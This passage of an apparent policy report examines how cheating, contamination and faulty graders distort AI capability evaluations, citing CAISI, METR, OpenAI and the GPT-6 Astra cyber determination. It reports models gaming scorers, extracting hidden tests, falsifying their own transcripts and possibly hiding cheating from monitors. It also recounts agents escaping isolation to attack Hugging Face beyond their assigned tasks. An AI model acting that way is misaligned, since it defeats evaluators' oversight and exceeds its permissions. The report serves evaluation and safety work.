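| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | Marked them wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Reran them, 5 still correct | 82.62% | 82.07% |

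These changes are tiny. The 11 flagged solutions in Opus 4.6's multi-agent run were 0.87% of the questions, and the correction lowered its score by a quarter of a percentage point. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, and Opus 4.6 got 8 right. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong instead, the score would have been 85.94%, so the choice of correction method affected the score more than the leak did.

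Across the two models, 13 of the 22 rerun questions came out right the second time. The original answers were spurious as evidence, but in most cases the model could apparently have found the answer legitimately. (Some reruns might have used leaks that Anthropic has still not found.)

Anthropic had gone through something similar with Humanity's Last Exam. It blocked the sites listed in an appendix, had another Claude model review every transcript, and checked the flagged ones by hand. Later in February, a better detector found three more cases, and the score fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. This meant that twice within about a month of release, a better search for cheating had found cases that an earlier one missed. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold should treat its first count of such cases as a minimum.

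### How common it is

Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the logs of CAISI's past evaluations for runs in which a model passed by cheating. They count as cheating any solution that exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, whether or not the model knew it was breaking a rule.

CAISI found four runs on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, that models passed by finding flags or walkthroughs online. It reported these as 0.3% of runs, which implies a total of roughly 1,300. It also examined 2,490 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with five models each attempting 498 tasks. Two runs (0.1%) passed because the model looked up a later version of the code that already contained the fix. Five more (0.2%) passed because the model satisfied the automated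 checks without properly fixing the bug. The highest figure was 4.8%, on 15 tasks that require a model to exploit a particular known flaw. In those cases, models caused the required effect on the target server in some other way, which is reward hacking rather than looking up the answer.

CAISI published these shares, not corrected scores, but marking the runs wrong would lower the average pass rate by the same number of percentage points, which would hardly matter for most purposes.

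But CAISI's averages are a poor guide to how often a new model will look up answers. All four Cybench look-ups came from two of the newest and most capable models in the sample, three from OpenAI's GPT-5 and one from o3. The nine other models had none. CAISI's *Background* cites a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, which gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that more capable models generally cheated more. It also cites a finding by the evaluation company Scale AI that blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, cut models' performance by about 15%. A developer checking a threshold is nearly always testing its most capable model so far, so it should expect more look-ups than CAISI's averages suggest.

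Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked for flag guessing tried it on at least one Cybench task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none succeeded.

### Checking a suspicious score

The first step is to read the transcripts. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a transcript as a log of the agent's instructions, its commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and what the tools returned. A copied answer usually leaves a visible trail, such as a search for the challenge's name, a page containing the flag, and then the same flag in the model's submission.

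CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models to review them first. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the procedure. Three reviewer models each receive the transcript, a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what should and shouldn't count as cheating, the original score, and the intended solution. Each reports any cheating it finds, with a confidence from 1 to 10 and the relevant message numbers. CAISI reported detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and its staff confirmed each successful case of cheating by hand.

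Reviewers who weren't given the intended solution tended to mark legitimate solutions as cheating when a challenge hid its flag in an unusual way. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, because people can discard false detections later but will never see the cases the reviewers missed.

Once reviewers find a leak, the evaluator can block it. A blocklist stops only known leaks, so a list of approved sites is safer. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, and in its cyber tests it allows only software installation and approved sites. Even an offline test can leak. CAISI once found that agents had obtained a Cybench flag from a configuration file that CAISI had accidentally left within their reach.

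The evaluator can also rerun the whole test without the tool, as OpenAI did with deep research. If the questions are published, the difference between the two scores includes both the real help that browsing gives and the effect of looking up answers. Only the real help remains when the questions have never been online, so it's useful to include both kinds. The comparison also requires equal effort to improve the model's performance with and without browsing. OpenAI tuned one research version of deep research to do better offline but did not do the same with browsing on, so the gap between that version's two scores would understate the effect of browsing.

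If only a few runs are affected, the evaluator can leave the rest alone and rescore those. Suppose a model attempts 200 tasks and passes 120, a score of 60%, and reviewers find that it copied the answer in 30 of the passes. There are three ways to correct this:

- Mark the 30 runs wrong. The score is 90 out of 200, or 45%. This assumes that the model could not have solved any of those tasks by itself.
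- Drop them. The score is 90 out of 170, or 53%. This assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if people mostly write up the easy ones.
- Block the sources and rerun the 30 tasks. If the model now passes 12, the score is 102 out of 200, or 51%.

A rerun costs more, but it replaces an assumption with a measurement and is harder to abuse. With an alert threshold of 50%, a developer could clear this model by marking the copied answers wrong and call that the strict choice. Marking them wrong is strict in a capabilities ranking, but in a safety test it is more cautious to risk scoring the model too high than too low.

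### What an offline score leaves out

Turning off the browser stops agents from looking up answers, but it also removes a tool that real users have. CAISI acknowledges that full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the "ceiling" of a model's abilities. In its own cyber tests, agents also used the web for ordinary purposes such as reading documentation.

SecureBio's tests of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI summarises in the system card, are the clearest evidence that this matters. SecureBio found that the agent did about as well as o3 on biology tasks where searching and combining sources helps little, and better where it helps a lot. It judged that some of the new abilities would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. On ten very hard questions that depend on searching the scientific literature, the agent got 4 right, while o3 averaged 1.5.

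Ten questions is a very small sample, and SecureBio had picked ones that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any other model. But SecureBio also gave the agent 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, and the agent failed as o3 had, so the selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

Deep research showed a smaller gain. OpenAI found that browsing added four percentage points on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge that had never been published. The model could not have copied those answers, so this was a real improvement.

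Whether looking up an answer makes a score misleading depends on the threat. Capture-the-flag challenges stand in for systems with no published solution, so copying a write-up doesn't show how well a model would do against a new target. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, by contrast, is about helping novices make *known* threats. Much of the relevant information may already be in scientific papers, and most of the help a novice needs could be in finding, understanding and combining it, which an offline test would not measure.

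The threshold's 2021 baseline is a fair reason to discount a model that only returns a link to a paper, but a weaker reason to discount an agent that handles background reading, experimental design and practical advice in a single request, as SecureBio's virologists reported.

A developer should report two scores, one offline and one with browsing on but the answers blocked. The second is usually more relevant to a threshold about what people could do with the model. If it is high and the offline score is low, the developer has to find out why before treating the alarm as false. Browser access can explain the high score, but an attacker may also use the model with a browser.

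### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents went beyond searching for answers and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must turn software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had invited in, found that about 1,200 agents managed to communicate anyway and about 700 joined the attack. Some tasks were impossible because of a mistake in the benchmark, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

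OpenAI should discard the benchmark scores from these runs. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks. The scorer would have accepted those answers, but the agents wrongly believed that it would also check how they got them. A correct answer is therefore no evidence that an agent did the task, and neither is a failure evidence of weakness, because the agent may have spent its time on the scorer or had an impossible task. To get a usable score, OpenAI would have to repair the tasks and rerun them in an environment the agents can't escape.

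Reading the transcripts would not be enough to make the scores reliable, because the agents also looked for ways to falsify their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained some falsified activity, all of it small in scale. Transcript review works well when a model copies an answer openly but is much weaker when the model expects a reviewer, so developers also need logs that the agents cannot alter.

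The break-in should raise a separate alarm under OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold. The agents went ahead with the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. This is a question of control more than capability, and it casts doubt on other tests that rely on the same isolation.

An alarm still doesn't establish that a model has crossed the threshold. Hundreds of agents shared information and divided up the work, so the attack doesn't show that a single agent could have managed it. Several models were also involved, although OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype. To decide whether a particular model had crossed the threshold, OpenAI would need to know what that model contributed and how much it depended on the other agents. But these uncertainties are not a reason to delay restricting the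 models.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity, which staff traced to the company's agents. The staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. Although that decision is easy to criticise in hindsight, the staff already knew that agents were behind the activity, so this was no longer an ordinary alert of the kind that usually comes to nothing.

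Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible, and OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that the agents were its own (Willison, 2026). A week later, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI had never planned to release that model, so a rule that applied only before release would not have covered it. OpenAI restricted access because of what the model did, so finding a fault in ExploitGym would not be a reason to lift the restriction.

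## Scores distorted by the test itself: METR's time-horizon estimates

ExploitGym, the benchmark OpenAI's agents were attempting when they attacked Hugging Face, contained impossible tasks and a scorer that would have accepted faked answers. METR's tests of AI agents have had similar faults. METR has published its corrections and many of its remaining doubts, so its main measure, the *time horizon*, is an unusually clear example of how much a faulty test can change a result.

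### From pass rates to a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert rather than the model. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an estimate of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

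The current version of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task several times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling, writes the curve with logarithms, but it is equivalent to

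p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

Suppose a model attempts thirty tasks once each. It passes eight of the ten that take an hour, five of the ten that take four hours, and two of the ten that take sixteen hours. The curve fits these results exactly with h = 4 hours and β = 1. The model's 50% horizon is therefore four hours, and its 80% horizon is one hour.

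METR calculates a confidence interval by resampling its own data. It draws groups of related tasks at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within each group, then attempts at each task, and fits the curve again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In the example, a redraw might contain no passes among ten sixteen-hour tasks, which would lower the horizon to 3 hours, or four passes, which would raise it to 6.5 hours. Each outcome has roughly a one in ten chance, so a couple of results on the longest tasks can change the estimate substantially.

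### How METR uses the figure

METR uses time horizons to judge whether a model is close to dangerous autonomy. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarises its evaluation of GPT-5, which assessed the risk of a catastrophic loss of control from that model or ones soon after it. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review suggested that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but also found many cases of cheating.

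When METR evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it asked whether the model's time horizon was a surprising break from the trend and projected the trend about six months ahead. METR also checked that it was not badly underestimating the model. Several of those checks depended on assurances from OpenAI, for example that METR had not missed a better way to elicit the model's abilities.

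This method can support an all-clear when a model's time horizon is far below a worrying level, because even a large error would not change the conclusion. It gets weaker as horizons lengthen. METR did not give a usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026.

### Three answers for one model

METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The time-horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

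| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The same thing happens on a smaller scale in the invented example. Suppose the model cheated on three of the eight sixteen-hour tasks it failed. The horizon is 4 hours if those runs count as failures and about 4.7 hours if the evaluator discards them. Counting them as passes raises it to about 10 hours, although this changes only three of the thirty results.

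As with copied answers, counting these runs as failures assumes that the model could not have done the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes assumes that it could have. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, had a smaller gap. According to an AI-generated news article by Smith, METR estimated its time horizon at about 5.7 hours with reward hacking counted as failure and about 13 hours with it counted as success, so the scoring rule alone still changed the estimate by more than a factor of two.

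METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, together with the long-term trend, suggested that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. This is a better basis for the conclusion than the lowest of three horizons, but OpenAI supplied some of the evidence, and the trend is least reliable as a guide if the model departs from it. OpenAI also had to approve the published report, although METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.

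METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it. But METR warned that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to avoid detection. A drop in the measured cheating rate could therefore mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. An evaluator that corrects only for the cheating it sees could give a higher score to a model that hides its cheating.

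### Faulty tasks and faulty graders

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its task suite. It changed or removed tasks whose descriptions were confusing, whose scoring contained errors, or which models could easily hack. It also added new tasks, doubled to 31 the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, and moved to different testing software. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

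Most of the new estimates were still inside the old confidence intervals. Because METR made all these changes together, nobody can tell how much of the movement came from repairing faults. But some estimates rose and others fell, which suggests that cleaning up a test won't necessarily make an alarm smaller.

A model can pass automatic tests without cheating and still write code that a careful engineer would reject. CAISI's log search found that 0.2% of bug-fixing runs passed without a proper fix, but that figure leaves out these cases because CAISI counted only cheating. METR reports on its time-horizon page that agents' performance drops substantially when it judges their work as a whole instead of using an algorithm. For a threshold about replacing human researchers, work that would need redoing should not count as a success.

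Graders and test software also reject correct work or stop the model from doing it. According to a comment on *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread, GPT-5's time horizon would have been 161 minutes instead of 137, or 18% longer, without "spurious failures". Configuration mistakes can affect ordinary question sets too. OpenAI corrected the scores for HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, in the GPT-6 Astra system card after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation.

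A few bad tasks distort a time-horizon estimate more when the evaluator wants to measure higher reliability. METR (2026) gives an example in which broken or unfair tasks prevent any model from scoring above 98% on a benchmark. Every model's estimated 99% horizon would then be zero, however capable the model was. To measure the 99% horizon properly, METR thinks it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in well under 1% of them. High-reliability horizons matter because some dangerous activities might require an agent to work for a long time without a serious mistake, and the 50% horizon provides little evidence of whether it can.

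### Too few long tasks

The best models now pass most of METR's tasks, which leaves few failures on longer tasks for estimating where the success curve falls. The suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its estimates, often a factor of two in either direction.

*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the first version of the suite, counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for leading models, so passing one or two more could noticeably lengthen a model's estimated horizon. It suggests that a developer could exploit this by fine-tuning a model on cybersecurity and machine-learning problems. Passing tasks of eight hours or more, whether by luck or by overfitting, would probably lengthen the horizon further, and the critique cites the result for Claude Opus 4.5 as an example.

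The larger version 1.1 solved the problem only briefly. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated. When it added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. All three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, or at least their upper limits, exceed 16 hours.

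*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* shows how much the missing tasks can affect an estimate. It used a different suite to measure what the model could do without writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra passed nearly every task, and the initial fit gave a horizon of 150 minutes. Adding hypothetical longer tasks to the data cut the estimate for the same model to about 19 minutes.

METR's newest capability tests have not solved the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*, report that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. In the same month, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines research speed inside a company instead of a score on fixed tasks.

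### Errors in the human times and the curve

Time horizons also depend on how accurately METR timed people. Nguyen and Fithian note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that 29% of the task lengths are experts' estimates, because METR had no usable timings for those tasks. METR finds that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual human attempts are within about a factor of three.

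These errors tend to inflate the time-horizon estimates. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to include many that METR overestimated, just as the highest scores in an exam tend to include some luck. A model that passes those tasks gets credit for more human work than it did. METR tried to remove the effect by adding noise to the data and using the resulting changes to project what the estimates would be with no noise. This suggested lowering the estimates for the best models by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything between no reduction and 60%.

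The figures may also be too low, because METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who would have needed much longer and gave up. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic timing error as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimate of how fast horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so these errors are a bigger problem for a developer comparing one model with a fixed cutoff than for someone tracking progress.

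The logistic curve can also give a model a longer time horizon because it failed very short tasks. The curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail these tasks, but models occasionally do. Fitting those failures flattens the curve, which moves the point where it crosses 50% toward longer tasks. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

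A mistake in METR's code had also been flattening the curves. The code used regularization, a statistical technique that in this case penalized steep curves, and the penalty was strong enough to affect the results. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The old penalty had tended to overstate the horizons of strong models and understate those of weak ones.

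Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated from the data how difficulty increases with human time. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. A tenfold increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This complicates METR's practice of looking for a sudden break in the trend, because a model's measured horizon could jump without an equally large gain in ability.

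In its March note, METR measured how several reasonable changes to its analysis affect the time-horizon estimates for recent models. The first column below lists these changes.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Use another plausible curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Cap every task's length at 8 hours | Down by 10% to 15% |
| Use only private tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) | Down by 40%, from 11 h 59 min to 7 h 11 min |
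| Use only private tasks (most other models) | Usually within 5% to 10%, in either direction |
| Adjust for noise in human times (Claude Opus 4.6) | Down by 36%, to 7 h 38 min |

After investigating, METR was not convinced that contamination explained the large drop on private tasks, even though the public tasks and their solutions are online. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Almost all the difference came from a small set of research-engineering tasks that reward optimisation, which Opus 4.6 is particularly good at. Removing those tasks might therefore remove evidence of real skill in AI research, which is what a self-improvement threshold concerns.

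Such choices are easy to combine. When METR uses only private tasks and adjusts for noise, its calculation gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the original 12 hours. Each step has a reasonable argument behind it, so a developer that wanted a lower number could get one without making anything up, while ignoring the argument from failed human attempts that would raise the estimate again.

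### Whether a wide interval is a reason to dismiss an alarm

An interval this wide makes the time horizon's point estimate a poor basis for a determination, but it doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. The width alone is therefore not a reason to rule out safeguards.

Suppose a policy set an alert at a horizon of 20 hours, though none of the policies described earlier contains such a number. Under METR's standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate of 11.3 hours is below the alert, but its interval of 5 to 40 hours includes 20. If we treat the upper half of the interval as half of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 19% chance that the true horizon is over 20 hours. That is above the 17% cutoff for a pause in the earlier invented example, and far above the 2% cutoff for safeguards.

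Doing the same with the estimate that discards the cheating runs gives a probability of about 93%. These figures are crude, partly because a confidence interval is not strictly a statement of probability and doesn't reflect what the evaluator already knew. METR knew, for example, that OpenAI's other scores looked unremarkable. But the developer would have to use that other evidence, rather than the width of the interval, to justify a lower probability.

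METR explained why it did not believe the upper limit of more than 20 hours on its time-horizon estimate for Opus 4.5. Its staff had used the model and seen how it did on particular tasks and other benchmarks, and they said they would be surprised if further work showed a horizon that long. Readers can check those reasons and disagree with them, which they can't do if a developer only says that the result was too noisy.

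The published interval may also be too narrow. METR's resampling accounts for which tasks are in the suite, but not for errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals by 14%. The interval also leaves out the choice of how to score cheating, which affected GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate more than all the uncertainty the interval includes.

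If any interval that reaches the threshold justifies a pause, a sloppy test with an enormous interval will always justify one. This is a fair objection to pausing automatically. But the developer can narrow the interval more easily than anyone else, by paying for longer tasks and more human timings, and a rule-out standard gives it a reason to do so.

### Correcting in both directions

An alarm gives people a reason to look for errors that inflated the score. They review the suspicious passes and remove any that the model did not earn. Few people check the failures as carefully, so the corrected score can be less accurate than the original.

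Suppose a model solves 100 of 200 tasks, but the grader passes 12 that the model did not solve and fails 12 that it did. The score is still 50%, because the errors cancel. If a reviewer then finds and removes only the false passes, the score falls to 44%. Each correction was justified, but if the alert threshold is 50%, the reviewer has wrongly cleared a model that meets it.

METR takes some precautions against this. Before the main test, it tries the model on a separate group of tasks and adjusts the agent software to deal with spurious failures. Afterwards, it checks that the model had a large enough token budget. Its search for reward hacking is more elaborate. AI models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people flag others, and several reviewers examine the flagged runs before METR changes any scores.

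A fairer review would include passes and failures drawn at random in equal proportions, as well as the runs that look suspicious. Before seeing the grader's verdict, reviewers would judge whether the model did the work. In the example, reviewers would examine all 200 runs, or a sample of perhaps 50 passes and 50 failures. The sample should contain about six false passes and six false failures, enough for the developer to see that removing only the false passes would make the score less accurate.

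## GPT-6 Astra: an alarm checked for contamination and confirmed

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a hacking benchmark, but OpenAI suspected that the model had remembered some of what it needed. The company then tested Astra on software flaws that had become public too recently to be in its training data, and had experts test it on real products. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

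### Four weeks from alarm to release

OpenAI's framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that the model can find *zero-days*, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. The second is that the model, given only a general goal, can devise a new way of attacking a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish.

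OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level in Astra. Its public notice the next day cited several days of internal evaluations and expert opinion, but named no test and gave no score. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated test environments and encrypted model weights. Work that met them could continue, with monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

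Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told the White House about the delay. It said OpenAI could be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution". OpenAI treated its own doubt as a reason to hold the model, much as a rule-out standard would require.

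OpenAI made its determination on 1 September, 25 days after the notice, and released Astra on 3 September.

### What the perfect score could show

The benchmark, ExploitBench, tests a model on 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. For each one, the model receives a description of the flaw and the fix, and has to build a working attack. It gets five attempts, with partial credit for progress and full credit if any attempt succeeds. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%.

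OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that contamination may have inflated these results, because the flaws were old enough for Astra to have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used it to break in.

Astra used its knowledge of a real weakness, as a human hacker might, which isn't quite the same as remembering the answer to an exam question. An attacker could do the same against a company that never updates its software, but an old flaw is no help against an up-to-date system. The Critical threshold is about flaws that nobody has reported, so a score that depended on memory was spurious for that threshold.

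The perfect score was a good reason to test further, but even without contamination it would not have been enough to determine whether the model had reached the threshold. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw's location, whereas the zero-day condition requires the model to find the flaw itself. The benchmark also tests a single component without all the defences of a complete browser.

### How to test for contamination

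The most direct check is to ask the model to reproduce something it could only have gotten from the test, such as the exact wording of a solution. A model that recites a long solution word for word has almost certainly seen it. Failure to recite it is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the test, because the model may still have learned enough from it to improve its score.

Evaluators can also write new questions from material that became public after the model's training data ends. These are hard to memorise in advance, but the end date can be unclear because developers may add newer material late in training. The fix for a flaw can also appear in public code before anyone announces the flaw. The next model may also train on the new questions.

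Private test questions stay useful longer than public ones. SRE-Bench, another of the tests OpenAI ran on Astra, requires a model to work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Its 262 tasks come from 19 programs that the benchmark's makers developed privately. But outsiders can't easily check whether private questions are fair, and every test run risks exposing the questions to the model's developer.

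Evaluators can also alter existing questions. For TroubleshootingBench, one of OpenAI's biology tests, scientists wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several steps. Rewording a question catches a model that has memorised the text, but a model that recognises the problem can still recall the solution. To catch that, the evaluator has to change the problem itself, as with the hacking puzzles described earlier.

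All of these replacements share the weakness that the new questions may be harder or easier than the old ones. Testing an older model that has seen neither set can help separate the effect of difficulty from that of contamination. Suppose a new model scores 90% on the old questions and 60% on the new ones, while the older model scores 50% and 45%. The new questions seem to be about 5 points harder, so contamination might explain the other 25 points of the new model's drop. This assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally, which is often untrue.

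### The fresh set

OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws in the same browser component, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra scored 39.0%. The table compares this with the original benchmark and with two other tests where memory should help little.

| Test | Protection against memory | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
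| ExploitBench | None, the flaws were public | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026) | Flaws disclosed after Astra's cutoff | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench, one attempt | Privately written programs | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI test | All but one of the 22 flaws were zero-days | 4.5% | 45.5% |

The results table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a score of 5.5% on the fresh set for Sol, Astra's predecessor. According to a footnote, a 300-turn limit held that score down, and Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. Astra's score is seven times the lower figure but only a little over three times the higher one, which is the fairer comparison.

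Astra's fall from 100% to 39% doesn't show how much of its original score came from memory. Sol fell even further, from 78.5% to 11.5%, but it isn't a clean control because it may have seen the old flaws too. The fresh test is also probably harder, since it includes official releases of the browser, and OpenAI warns that some of the flaws may not permit a full attack at all. Astra still leads Sol on the fresh test, which uses flaws Astra is unlikely to have seen.

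The lead is also imprecise. With only 20 flaws, a score of 39% could have been as much as 21 points higher or lower depending on which ones OpenAI happened to include.

The most persuasive result was that Astra, while working on the fresh set, found two zero-days and used them as part of an attack. It could not have remembered a published solution for flaws nobody had reported, and finding such flaws is part of what the threshold describes. An evaluator who looked only at the percentage score could miss this. ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face incident, now uses an AI judge to reject any attack that relies on a flaw other than the intended one. That makes sense for measuring whether a model can exploit a given flaw, but an evaluator checking for Critical capability should read the rejected runs carefully.

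### Experts, and a test error they caught

OpenAI's experts then asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had the source code, ordinary research tools, web access, and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of Astra that work on parts of the task.

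Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts then found that the version they had supplied lacked some of the real product's security protections, a test error that could produce a false alarm. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and Astra succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

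This was the closest match to the zero-day condition, because the products were real and the model had to find the flaws itself. But the condition requires success on "many" systems, and OpenAI reports it on two. The operating-system attack also works only if the attacker already has an account on the machine. Since this was a laboratory test, it can't show how Astra would do against defenders who notice an intruder and respond.

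### What outside testers found

Before release, the security company Irregular tested Astra on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. But it solved none of the hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of Astra's successes against a browser came in a test with a protective layer switched off, which an attacker would normally have to get past too.

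Irregular's failures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's determination, since both Critical conditions refer to hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may have used different products, amounts of computing power or definitions of "hardened". OpenAI's experts reported success against official, hardened software, so Irregular's failures don't refute the determination, but they do suggest that Astra was near the boundary in September rather than far beyond it. Irregular's results made no difference to the August hold, because OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the capability, and those results would not have ruled it out either.

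Later evidence makes the determination look sounder. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, described tests on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed all 12, and Sol failed every time.

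The range provides evidence on the condition about whole operations, which OpenAI's September evidence barely addressed, but the results describe only capability because the institute disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. If Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain why the Astra models succeeded and Sol didn't, but it could have made the range easier than the institute intended.

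### When a contaminated test can simply go

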